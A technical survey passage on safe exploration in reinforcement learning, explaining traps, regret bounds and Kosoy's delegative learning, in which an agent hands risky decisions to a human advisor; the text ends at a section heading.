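# Safe exploration by delegation: regret bounds for environments with traps

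## Traps, regret and why a learner cannot manage alone

Safe exploration is the part of reinforcement learning concerned with how a machine can learn by acting without doing irreversible damage. Reinforcement learning studies agents, which are programs or machines that make decisions in surroundings they do not fully know, receive a numerical reward at each step, and aim to collect as much of it as possible. Most of its methods rely on trial and error, in which the agent takes an action, observes the result and adjusts. This works for a video game, where losing a life wastes a few seconds, but it is a poor way to learn surgery. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that most online learning algorithms essentially try all possible behaviours to see what works, which nobody wants from a surgical robot.

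One remedy is delegation, in which the agent hands some of its decisions to a person or policy that can already avoid irreversible errors. To explain why an agent might need delegation and what a guarantee for it would have to contain, we need a model of the environment, a measure of performance and a definition of an irreversible error.

### The agent and its environment

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a transition rule and a reward function. The transition rule gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. The reward function assigns each state a number from 0 to 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

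For a robot that operates on a patient, the state records what matters at each moment, such as the position of the blade, the tissue it touches and the patient's blood pressure. The actions might be to advance the blade by a millimetre, to withdraw it or to seal a vessel. The patient's anatomy determines the transition rule. Advancing the blade usually deepens the cut slightly but occasionally severs an artery. A crude reward would be 1 for every step on which the patient is stable and 0 otherwise. The robot knows which states and actions are possible, but it does not know some or all of the transition rule.

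A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be a fixed table with one action per state or depend on everything the agent has observed so far, and it may choose at random. A learning algorithm is a policy that maps past observations to probabilities for the next action. The impossibility argument below assumes nothing else about the algorithm, however complex it is.

### Regret

Regret is the expected reward of a reference policy minus the expected reward of the agent, when both start from the same state. Kosoy's reference is the best policy for the true environment. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, compare the agent with a mentor instead, who may be less than optimal. Over a fixed horizon of T steps the definition reads

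Regret(T) = E[r*₁ + r*₂ + … + r*_T] − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where E denotes the expected value, the starred rewards come from the reference policy's run and the plain ones from the agent's. The two runs are separate. After a few steps the agent and the reference policy may be in quite different states, and the agent pays for the difference on every later step.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent loses a constant amount per step however long it runs, and in that sense it never learns. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so that regret per step goes to zero. For example, if regret grows as the square root of T, the total is 100 after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and 1,000 after 1,000,000 steps, or 0.001 per step. The total still rises because the agent still makes errors, but they make up a shrinking share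 of its steps. Researchers call an algorithm with sublinear regret "no-regret".

Many papers have no fixed horizon and use discounting. They multiply the reward at step n by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), and this number plays the part of T: it is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Kosoy multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − γ and obtains the normalized utility

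U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

U is a weighted average of the rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1. The regret against the best policy does too. A reward of 1 forever gives U = 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for the first hundred steps and 0 from then on gives U of about 0.63.

Normalized regret corresponds to regret per step. "Sublinear" means that normalized regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1 or, equivalently, that unnormalized regret grows more slowly than 1/(1 − γ). A reader who compares papers has to convert between the two forms. For example, an unnormalized bound that grows as (1/(1 − γ))^(3/4) is the same as a normalized bound that shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4). Ignoring constants, at γ = 0.9999 this bound is a loss of 1,000 out of a possible 10,000, or 0.1 after normalization.

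The limit here is taken as γ approaches 1, not as time goes to infinity. Each value of γ defines a new problem, which the agent faces from its first step, and a higher value requires it to look further ahead. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, measure this with an effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining discount weight falls to a chosen small fraction of the total. For γ = 0.99 and a fraction of one per cent, it is 459 steps. An agent with a low γ can therefore ruin its distant future and lose almost no measured utility, but as γ approaches 1 the horizon lengthens and that damage counts.

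### Traps

A trap is a state from which an agent cannot recover the long-run reward once available to it, whatever it does next. For the surgical robot, the patient's death is a trap. Kosoy characterizes a trap as a state after which regret grows at least linearly.

An action's limiting value in a given state is the highest normalized utility that any policy could still achieve after that action, in the limit as γ goes to 1. In Kosoy's definition, the action avoids traps if no other action in that state has a higher limiting value. Temporary losses vanish in this limit, so only permanent losses count. For instance, a detour of fifty steps lowers normalized utility by at most 50(1 − γ), which goes to zero.

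A machine can still work and be in a trap. If it could earn 0.9 per step before overheating but only 0.6 afterwards, it loses about 0.3T in reward over a long run of T steps. An action can also fail the test if it only rarely does harm. Suppose the best action in some state earns 1 per step forever, while another is harmless 99 times out of 100 and otherwise ends all reward. The second action's limiting value is 0.99 rather than 1, so it fails the test, even though an observer would usually see nothing go wrong. A long repair that loses a lot of reward is not a trap if full performance returns afterwards.

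Ignorance alone does not produce linear regret. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes a class of environments with N possible outputs, only one of which is correct, and the agent can find it only by trying them in some order. For every order, there is an environment in which the first N − 1 attempts fail. N − 1 may be large, but it does not depend on T. Once the agent finds the correct output, it can repeat it forever, and its regret per step goes to zero. In an environment with traps, the agent may be unable to recover from a failed attempt.

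### Two worlds and one first move

Kosoy illustrates the difficulty with an example that has two states and two actions. In the a-safe world, the agent starts in state s₁, and as long as it takes action a, it stays there and receives a reward of 1 per step. If it ever takes action b, it moves to state s₂ and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. In the b-safe world, the actions are swapped, so b keeps the agent in s₁ and a sends it to s₂. The agent knows that it is in one of these worlds but not which.

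Suppose the agent's first action is b with probability p. It has seen only the starting state, which looks the same in both worlds, so p is the same in both. In the a-safe world, an agent that begins with b collects only the starting state's reward of 1, while the best policy collects T, so the agent's regret is at least p(T − 1). In the b-safe world, the fatal first action is a, which the agent takes with probability 1 − p, so its regret is at least (1 − p)(T − 1). These two bounds add up to T − 1, so in at least one of the worlds the agent's regret is at least (T − 1)/2, or about T/2.

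With T = 1,000, an agent that tosses a fair coin has a regret of at least 499.5 in each world. An agent that favours a, with p = 0.1, lowers the bound to about 100 in the a-safe world but raises it to about 899 in the b-safe world. The same problem arises with discounting. A fatal first step yields a normalized utility of 1 − γ instead of the achievable 1, a regret of γ, so the agent's regret in the worse world is at least γ/2. This bound approaches one half as γ approaches 1, whereas learning requires the regret to approach zero.

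A better algorithm cannot avoid this, because the argument holds however the agent arrives at p. An agent with more computing power or a finer exploration rule must still choose some probability of taking b when its history is empty. Averaging regret over the two worlds does not help either, because if both are equally likely, the bound on average regret is (T − 1)/2 for every p.

Waiting does not help either, as a small variation shows. Suppose the agent has a familiar action that gives a reward of 1/2 per step and reveals nothing, and an untried action that leads to a reward of 1 per step forever in the good world and 0 forever in the bad one. The agent waits τ steps before trying the unknown action, with τ = T if it never does. Its regret is then τ/2 in the good world and (T − τ)/2 in the bad one. These sum to T/2 for every τ, so its expected regret is at least T/4 in one of the worlds.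 Regret is therefore linear in T even for an agent that stays perfectly safe by never trying the unknown action.

Plaut and co-authors call the same dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. An unexplored action may lead to paradise or disaster, so they argue that the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, regret under their definition is T − 1, as in Kosoy's example. The argument appeared earlier in the theory of universal agents. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls it "HeavenHell" and uses a first action that fixes every later reward at 1 or 0. It applies the argument to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be generating its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. Even AIXI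 cannot approach the best achievable reward both in the world where a given action leads to Heaven and in the one where it leads to Hell.

A result by Cohen and colleagues suggests that the problem extends beyond the two-state example to richer environments, where one might expect a good exploration strategy to find warning signs. They consider agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Such an agent can never quite stop experimenting, since a course of action it has abandoned might be the best one. If the true environment offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or reaches what they call incapacitation, a state in which it no longer has any recognizable opportunity to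 bring about its own destruction. They argue that this would be a huge loss of capacity for a capable agent in the real world.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every computable environment, which is an extremely demanding standard. It does not apply to an agent that can rule out some environments in advance, but such an agent needs grounds for ruling them out.

### What beliefs can and cannot do

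Many algorithms in this field represent uncertainty with a list of hypotheses, each a possible description of the environment, and assign each one a probability. The probabilities before any observation are the prior, and those after an observation are the posterior. To update, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

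Suppose the surgical robot assigns equal probability to a strand of tissue being an artery or harmless connective tissue. A sensor reports a pulse with probability 0.8 if the strand is an artery and 0.2 if it is not. After one such report, multiplying each prior by the probability of the report gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A second, independent report raises the probability of an artery to about 0.94. The robot has learned about a possible trap without touching it, so harmless observations are sometimes enough to learn an environment with traps.

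In the two-world example there is no such sensor. Before the first action, the posterior equals the prior, one half for each world. Suppose the agent takes b and finds itself in s₂. This outcome has probability 1 under the a-safe hypothesis and 0 under the b-safe hypothesis, so the agent is now certain which world it is in, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

A lopsided prior reduces regret, but the regret still grows linearly with T. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that it is in the a-safe world, and that this confidence is well calibrated. If it always takes a, its average regret is 0.05(T − 1). Posterior sampling, a common method in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the posterior and acts as if it were true, does worse on the first move. It chooses b 5 per cent of the time in the a-safe world and a 95 per cent of the time in the b-safe world, for an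 average loss of about 0.095(T − 1). The random draw makes the agent test its less likely hypotheses, which is useful if mistakes do little harm but ruinous if a single test can do permanent damage.

### Where the missing information can come from

The agent cannot learn the decisive fact about a world like this by acting in it, so something else has to supply that fact or make it unnecessary. Plaut and colleagues sort the options into three kinds: assumptions that errors are recoverable, prior knowledge, and external help. Assuming that errors are recoverable, for example because the environment resets periodically or is an MDP in which every state can be reached from every other, rules out both of Kosoy's worlds. The designer has to be right that the environment satisfies this assumption.

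One approach is to allow traps in the environment but give the agent prior knowledge of where they are. Some researchers assume that the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic. Others give it a policy that is certain to be safe, together with periodic resets. Kosoy considers prior knowledge a modest assumption, at least for tasks that people can already perform, since those people have the knowledge. But it is hard to transfer to the agent. A surgeon's knowledge, for example, is complex and partly intuitive, and may be impossible in practice to write down as a mathematical specification. Kosoy therefore prefers a learning protocol with a human in the loop.

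In the two-world example, such a protocol needs to delegate only one step. Suppose the agent hands its first action to an advisor who knows which world they are in and avoids the trap. If the advisor takes a, the agent's posterior puts all its probability on the world where a is safe. The agent can take a by itself from then on, and its regret is zero.

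## How standard guarantees avoid the problem of traps

Most regret theorems involve no advisor and instead assume that every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues describe three forms of this assumption: periodic resets, a way back from every state, and a definition of regret that ignores what the agent has already lost. In the formulas below, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and T is the total number of steps. Õ means that a bound omits constants and logarithmic factors.

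### Episodes with resets

An episodic problem consists of many short runs of τ steps. After each run, the environment restarts from a state that does not depend on the agent's earlier actions, as when a chess program begins a new game after a loss.

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, prove a bound for posterior sampling in this setting. The agent draws a new MDP from its posterior at the start of each episode and keeps to the best policy for it until the episode ends. Each episode's regret counts from its own starting state, and the total over all episodes satisfies

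E[Regret(T)] = O(τS√(AT log(SAT))).

The expectation also averages over environments, weighted by the agent's prior. Regret can be much larger in an environment with low prior probability.

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that holds with high probability in every environment of this kind. Their algorithm follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. It estimates the value of each action from past data and adds a bonus, which in the simpler of its two versions shrinks as 1/√N after N trials. An action that the agent has never tried in some state gets the highest value that a whole episode could yield. The agent always takes the action with the highest total, so it keeps testing unfamiliar actions until the data show that they are worse. The bonuses over N trials add up to roughly 2√N, which is why regret grows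 as the square root of time. The refined version achieves

Regret = Õ(√(τSAT))

once T ≥ τ³S³A and SA ≥ τ, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With ten states, two actions and ten-step episodes, the condition on T requires two million steps. The expression √(τSAT) is then 20,000, or 0.01 per step.

Suppose that Kosoy's a-safe world resets every 100 steps. A posterior-sampling agent that gives both worlds equal probability draws the wrong one half of the time. If it does, it takes b, collects a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 on the other 99, and then restarts in s₁ knowing which action is fatal. Its total expected regret is 49.5 for any T. An optimistic agent that does not begin with a list of two hypotheses can repeat the fatal move in many episodes before its exploration bonus shrinks. These repetitions do little harm in a video game, but a surgical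 robot would harm another patient each time.

### A way back from every state

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, do without resets and study a single uninterrupted run. They require instead that the agent can get from any state to any other, and they measure how long this takes by the diameter,

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[L(s → s′, π)],

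where L(s → s′, π) is the number of steps that policy π needs to reach s′ from s for the first time. To find D, one takes the fastest policy for each pair of states and then the average travel time of the slowest pair. D is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating. In that case the highest achievable average reward per step, ρ*, is the same from every starting state, and Jaksch and colleagues define regret as Tρ* minus the rewards that the agent collects.

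Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic about whole environments. From its counts of past transitions and rewards, it computes an estimate and a margin of error for each action in each state. Every MDP within these margins is plausible. UCRL2 picks the plausible MDP that would allow the highest average reward and follows the best policy for it until it has doubled its number of trials of some action in some state. Then it computes new estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret satisfies

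Regret(T) ≤ 34·D·S·√(AT log(T/δ)).

The regret bound depends on the diameter D because an exploratory action may take the agent into a bad region, and getting back can take up to D steps. Jaksch and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this dependence entirely. For any algorithm and any suitable values of S, A, D and T, they construct an MDP in which the algorithm's expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT).

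Regret over T steps can never exceed T, so the upper bound is informative only when it is below T. With ten states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 530 million steps. Doubling the diameter requires more than four times as many. If the diameter is infinite, the bound is uninformative for any number of steps.

The a-safe world has an infinite diameter because no policy leads from s₂ back to s₁, so the theorem does not apply. Regret still reflects the damage, since an agent that begins with b has regret T − 1 when the benchmark is the average reward available from s₁.

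The theorem applies again if the agent has a probability p of returning to s₁ on each step in s₂. The return then takes 1/p steps on average, which is also the diameter. With p = 0.01, an agent that makes a mistake spends about 100 steps in s₂ on average. With p = 0.000001, the diameter is a million, and an agent that falls into s₂ at the start of a 1,000-step run has a 99.9 per cent chance of spending the whole run there. Although the environment is formally communicating, s₂ is effectively a trap over that horizon.

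The diameter can also make an environment look harder than it is. A warehouse robot might need 1,000 steps on average to enter a storeroom, because the door rarely opens, but only one to leave. The diameter is then at least 1,000, even though a robot that starts in the storeroom loses only about one step's reward. The bias span is a finer measure. A state's bias is the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that an optimal policy gains or loses by starting there, and the span is the highest bias minus the lowest. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than the diameter. Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL algorithm has a regret bound with the span in place of D, but the agent has to know an upper limit on the span in advance. This bound still excludes traps, because it requires the best average reward to be the same from every state. In the a-safe world, the best average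 is 1 from s₁ and 0 from s₂.

### States that the agent can never reach

An environment can have an infinite diameter without being dangerous. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) points out that designers often include states that cannot occur. In a standard taxi simulation, the states are all combinations of the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, and 100 of the 500 are unreachable. An optimistic algorithm assigns the maximum reward to states it has never seen, and some chance to reaching them. Its regret is linear because it keeps searching for these states.

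TUCRL, the algorithm that Fruit and colleagues propose, suspends such searches. If by step t the agent has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/(SA)) times without reaching a new state, TUCRL assumes that this action cannot lead to one. The threshold rises with t, so TUCRL later reconsiders actions that it has rarely repeated. After an initial phase in which regret may be linear, the main term of its bound is

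Õ(D_C √(Γ_C S_C A T)),

where the subscript C restricts each quantity to the states that the agent can reach, and Γ_C is the largest number of next states that one action can lead to. In the taxi simulation, UCRL's regret grew linearly while TUCRL learned as the theory predicts. Without the 100 impossible states, the two performed similarly.

TUCRL's theorem excludes traps because it requires that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, although the paper's abstract claims efficient exploration in any finite MDP. The guarantee allows for states that the agent can never reach, but not for reachable states from which it can never return. In the a-safe world, the agent can reach s₂ in one step and cannot return, so the condition fails.

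Regret can grow faster when some states may be unreachable, even if nothing is dangerous. In a communicating MDP, UCRL2's regret eventually grows only as the logarithm of T. Fruit and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm cannot always match this rate when some states may be unreachable. Their example has two states, x and y, and an action b that leads from x to y with an unknown probability ε. If ε is positive, b is the best action in x and the best average reward is 1. If ε is zero, another action is best and the best average reward is 1/2, but no finite number of failed attempts to reach y can show that ε is exactly zero.

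Fruit and colleagues call an algorithm efficient if, for every positive ε, its regret is below T/6 after a number of steps at most polynomial in 1/ε. No such algorithm can also keep its regret within a power of log T when ε is zero. An agent that achieved the logarithmic rate would have to give up on b so early that, in some worlds where persisting with b is the better choice, its regret would stay linear for exponentially many steps. Fruit and colleagues argue that efficient learning matters more than the logarithmic rate.

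### Regret measured from the state already reached

Some definitions of regret allow traps in the environment but stop counting the loss once the agent has entered one. Kosoy describes a form of episodic regret for environments that never reset, which compares the agent in each episode with a policy that behaves as the agent did in all earlier episodes and optimally in the current one. Both start the episode with any lasting damage the agent has already done, so that damage doesn't add to the regret for later episodes.

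Suppose an agent in the a-safe world takes b on its first step, and we divide a 1,000-step run into ten episodes. Its regret is 99 in the first episode and 0 in each of the other nine, although it collects a total reward of 1 out of a possible 1,000. Kosoy adds that algorithms with sublinear regret in this sense, if they work for a sufficiently general class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

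Asymptotic optimality, a standard from the theory of universal agents, rests on the same comparison. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define it in terms of two values. V*(h) is the highest normalized value that any policy can still achieve after the history h, and V^π(h) is the value of the agent's own policy π after the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in each of them,

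V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞,

where h_t is the agent's history up to step t. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first n steps goes to zero as n grows. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

In the two-world example, every deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in both worlds, even one that ignores its observations. In the a-safe world, the agent either takes a forever, which is optimal, or eventually takes b and ends up in s₂. Every policy earns 0 there, so the agent's value equals the optimal value. The same holds in the b-safe world with the actions swapped. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent would count as optimal if it actively pursued a policy that led to an inescapable "hell" state. They suspect that learning algorithms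 cannot avoid this problem in environments with irreversible errors.

In larger classes of environments, however, asymptotic optimality is very hard to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Such a policy would eventually have to stop trying a seemingly worthless action many times in a row, and one can then construct an environment in which doing so unlocks a high reward. Agents that explore at random can do better. Cohen and colleagues mention one called Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting and explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

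### What thorough exploration leads to

Cohen and colleagues' theorem that every event either happens or becomes inaccessible applies to agents like Inq. It assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities, including non-MDPs, and that the true environment is one of these. The true environment must also satisfy a condition they call No Heaven, which requires that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually stays below the maximum of 1 by some margin.

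An event is "accessible" here if there is a computable plan of k steps, a recognizable type of situation that recurs forever, and a fixed ε > 0 such that an agent carrying out the plan in that situation brings about the event with probability at least ε.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent carries out the plan only nine times. Another computable environment is identical to the true one except that the tenth attempt brings the maximum reward forever after. The agent cannot tell the two apart, because it never makes the tenth attempt. In the second environment, it passes up a value of 1 for something lower by a fixed margin each time the situation recurs, so it is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often. For plans of several steps, the proof uses induction on their length. After n separate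 attempts, the probability that the event has not happened is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

The a-safe world does not satisfy No Heaven, since an agent that takes a forever receives the maximum reward. But if the reward in s₁ is 0.9 instead of 1, the condition holds, and s₂ remains accessible for as long as the agent stays in s₁. The theorem then implies that the agent eventually takes b. Action a was always the best choice in this environment, but in some other computable environment, taking b once more would have led to a reward of 1 forever.

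The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because it covers only situations that recur with a positive long-run frequency. The theorem also doesn't bound when the event must happen, so an agent might survive for a very long time. However, Cohen and colleagues report that the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, try everything infinitely often even where No Heaven fails. They also consider their result more troubling than the known fact that algorithms with sublinear regret in communicating MDPs fall into traps in other environments. Asymptotic optimality is much weaker than sublinear regret, since it requires only that the agent eventually does as well as it still can.

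One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he could not rule out having missed an enormous opportunity.

### Agents too cautious to learn

A Bayes-optimal agent can decline such experiments. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its posterior, including the value of what it would learn by following that policy. AIXI is such an agent. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Lattimore and Hutter report that Orseau refuted this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

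Cohen and colleagues give a worked example with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either never gives a reward or gives a reward of 1 at every step from some unknown step i onward. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "never" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the probability that action 1 gives a reward at step 0 is 1/4. If the agent tries action 1 once, keeps taking it if it gives a reward, and otherwise returns to action 0, its expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Without the trial, its value is 0.5, so the trial is worthwhile.

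Suppose the agent tries action 1 again at step 100 and gets no reward. This rules out every i up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. A further trial is now worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 150, the agent loses 1/2 per step from then on, and its regret is linear.

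The agent in this example had evidence for its pessimism, but AIXI can be pessimistic because of its prior alone. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs such a prior from any computable policy, for instance one that always presses the same button. It defines an environment that behaves like an ordinary mixture of all computable environments while the agent follows this policy, and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The "dogmatic" prior weights this environment and the ordinary mixture in the ratio 1 to ε, so deviating has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, AIXI keeps pressing the button as long as it expects a value of more than about 0.01 from doing so.

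Experience cannot correct this belief, because as long as the agent conforms, both parts of the prior predict the same observations and their relative weights never change. This happens even though the prior gives every computable environment a positive probability and so does not exclude the true one.

Excessive caution of this kind also does not protect against traps. The agent avoids only the dangers that its prior makes likely, and the policy it keeps following may itself be the harmful one. Even so, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high, given what happens to agents that never stop.

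### When the assumptions are reasonable

Resets are a natural assumption in games and simulations, where a program can crash a car thousands of times and start again. They also satisfy the condition that Fruit and colleagues place on the starting state, as in the taxi problem or Atari games. Outside simulation, the theory of communicating MDPs suits tasks in which mistakes waste time but do no lasting damage, such as a warehouse robot turning into the wrong aisle. The diameter should then be small compared with the length of the run. Regret measured from the present state is useful for checking whether an agent still acts as well as it can after an accident, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to expose the agent to the risk of that accident.

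Kosoy argues that training an agent entirely in simulation, and deploying it only once it has finished learning, fails if the simulation does not reflect all the intricacies of the physical world. Kosoy names spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as tasks where fatal training errors are unacceptable. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations in deployment that its training did not contain, and that models often behave unpredictably in those situations.

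Assuming that errors are recoverable when they are not can also be unusually harmful. Cohen and colleagues compare this assumption with the assumption that noise is normally distributed. An algorithm that assumes normal noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise is different, but one that assumes recoverable errors may fail catastrophically, because it treats an irreversible action like any other untested one.

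## Handing an action to an advisor: the rules and what the advisor must satisfy

Delegation allows proofs of regret bounds for environments with traps, but these proofs need an assumption about the advisor. If the advisor always acted optimally, the agent would have little to do except copy, and few people meet that standard. Between 2017 and 2019, Kosoy weakened the assumption so that the advisor must never enter a trap but needs to act optimally only occasionally.

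### One extra action

Kosoy credits the setting, under the name "ask for help", to Jeffery Clouse. Clouse's dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), combines trial and error with learning from a more skilled performer. Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for such a setting.

The agent has all its ordinary actions and one extra action, ⊥, which means "delegate". If the agent takes an ordinary action, the environment responds as usual and the advisor does nothing. If the agent takes ⊥, the advisor must choose an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent then observes the advisor's action and the new state.

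Let υ(c | s) be the probability that the advisor takes action c in state s, and P(s′ | s, c) the probability that this action leads to state s′. After a delegation in state s, the agent observes the pair (c, s′) with probability

υ(c | s) · P(s′ | s, c).

The two factors correspond to two things the agent can learn from a single delegation. The advisor's choice is evidence of what the advisor considers acceptable, and the new state is evidence of what the action does. Each of the agent's hypotheses therefore pairs a transition rule with an advisor policy, and the agent updates its beliefs about both at once.

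In this protocol, delegating reduces the agent's reward only when the advisor's action is worse than the best one. Kosoy compares the agent with the best policy, which never needs to delegate.

### An advisor whose most likely action is optimal

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that knows neither the environment nor the reward function and never sees the rewards. The advisor knows the environment and the reward function, and the agent has to infer from the advisor's behaviour what is dangerous and what is worth achieving. "Inverse" refers to inferring rewards from behaviour. The environment need not be an MDP, so the next observation may depend on the whole history.

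Since the advisor is the only source of information about reward, its choices have to reflect the value of each action. Let L(a) be the normalized utility that the agent loses if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. An advisor is β-rational if, after every history and for every action a,

probability of a ≤ e^(−βL(a)) × probability of the advisor's most likely action.

A higher β makes high-loss actions rarer. The condition also applies to the most likely action, which can satisfy it only if its loss is zero. The advisor's most likely action must therefore be optimal in every situation, although the advisor may often choose something else.

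The theorem also requires β to grow faster than n^(2/3), where n is the horizon, about 1/(1 − γ). Kosoy illustrates this with three actions. Action 0 leads to a trap with a reward of 0 forever, action 1 gives 0 for one step, and action 2 gives 1 for one step. When n = 1,000,000, n^(2/3) is 10,000, so β = 10,000 is at the edge of what the theorem allows. The trap loses the whole normalized utility of 1, so the advisor must almost never enter it, with a probability of at most e^(−10,000). Action 1 loses only one step's reward, or 0.000001 after normalization, so the advisor can be nearly indifferent between actions 1 and 2, and the probability of action 1 may be e^(−0.01), or 99 per cent, of the probability of action 2.

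An agent that always delegates to this advisor earns about half of the achievable reward. It can do much better by counting the advisor's choices. Suppose the agent does not know which action has which effect, so it has six hypotheses, one for each ordering. It delegates for on the order of n^(2/3) steps, then always takes the action the advisor took most often. It needs this many observations because the advisor prefers that action only slightly, by a relative difference of n^(−1/3), which is 1 per cent in the example. Sampling error shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of observations, so detecting this difference takes on the order of n^(2/3) of them.

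In general, the agent computes the expected loss of each action under its current beliefs and delegates if none is below the threshold n^(−1/3)/β. This threshold balances the loss from acting alone against the loss from delegating. When the agent acts alone, it loses less than the threshold per step, which adds up to about n^(2/3)/β over the horizon. Each delegation loses at most on the order of 1/β, because the advisor rarely makes choices that lead to large losses. With about n^(2/3) delegations, this also adds up to n^(2/3)/β. A lower threshold would reduce the loss from acting alone but require more delegations.

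β must grow faster than n^(2/3) for the sum to go to zero as the horizon grows. If β only just meets this condition, normalized regret can shrink arbitrarily slowly. If β grows in proportion to n, normalized regret is of order n^(−1/3), and total regret is of order n^(2/3). This happens, for example, when the advisor weights each action by the exponential of its immediate reward and actions have no lasting effects.

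The constants are large. The proof bounds the expected number of delegations by

8A² ln N / (1 − 1/e)² × n^(2/3),

for A actions and N hypotheses. With three actions and six hypotheses, the factor in front of n^(2/3) is about 323, and the bound does not fall below n until n exceeds about 34 million. The agent in the three-action example may need far fewer delegations, but the theorem does not promise it.

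### The objection that soft choices are sometimes ruinous

An advisor that favours better actions without always taking the best one is called a soft maximizer. In the comments on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reader asked how such an advisor could protect against traps, since it takes every action, including ruinous ones, with positive probability. Kosoy agreed that the advisor may enter a trap but said the probability goes to zero as the horizon grows. For example, at n = 1,000 and β = 100, it is at most e^(−100) per delegation, which is negligible even over a few hundred delegations.

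The reader still objected that an agent with any positive probability p of entering a trap has regret of at least about pn over a horizon n, which is linear. Kosoy replied that this is true of a fixed policy as the horizon grows. In the theorem, both the agent's and the advisor's policies depend on the horizon, so the probability of entering a trap is p(n). If p(n) goes to zero as n grows, p(n) · n grows more slowly than n.

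This answers the mathematical objection, but the theorem still requires an advisor who becomes more careful as the horizon lengthens. A person with a fixed rate of fatal slips does not meet this requirement. Suppose a surgeon makes such a slip once in a million decisions. Ignoring constants, a horizon of a billion steps involves about a million delegations, so the probability of at least one fatal slip is about 63 per cent.

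The agent need not delegate forever, because no mistake is infinitely bad in Kosoy's framework. Normalized utility always lies between 0 and 1, so even a trap lowers utility by at most 1. The agent can therefore accept a small risk of a trap as long as that risk vanishes as n grows. A designer who regards some outcomes as unacceptable at any probability would need a different objective.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, make a related criticism of Kosoy's 2019 paper, which also fixes the discount factor in advance. They argue that its bound is not a no-regret guarantee, because it does not imply that average regret per step goes to zero over time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, for example, the rewards after step 10,000 together carry less than 0.005 per cent of the total weight, so a designer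 who wants good performance for longer has to choose a higher γ from the start.

### An advisor that is merely sane

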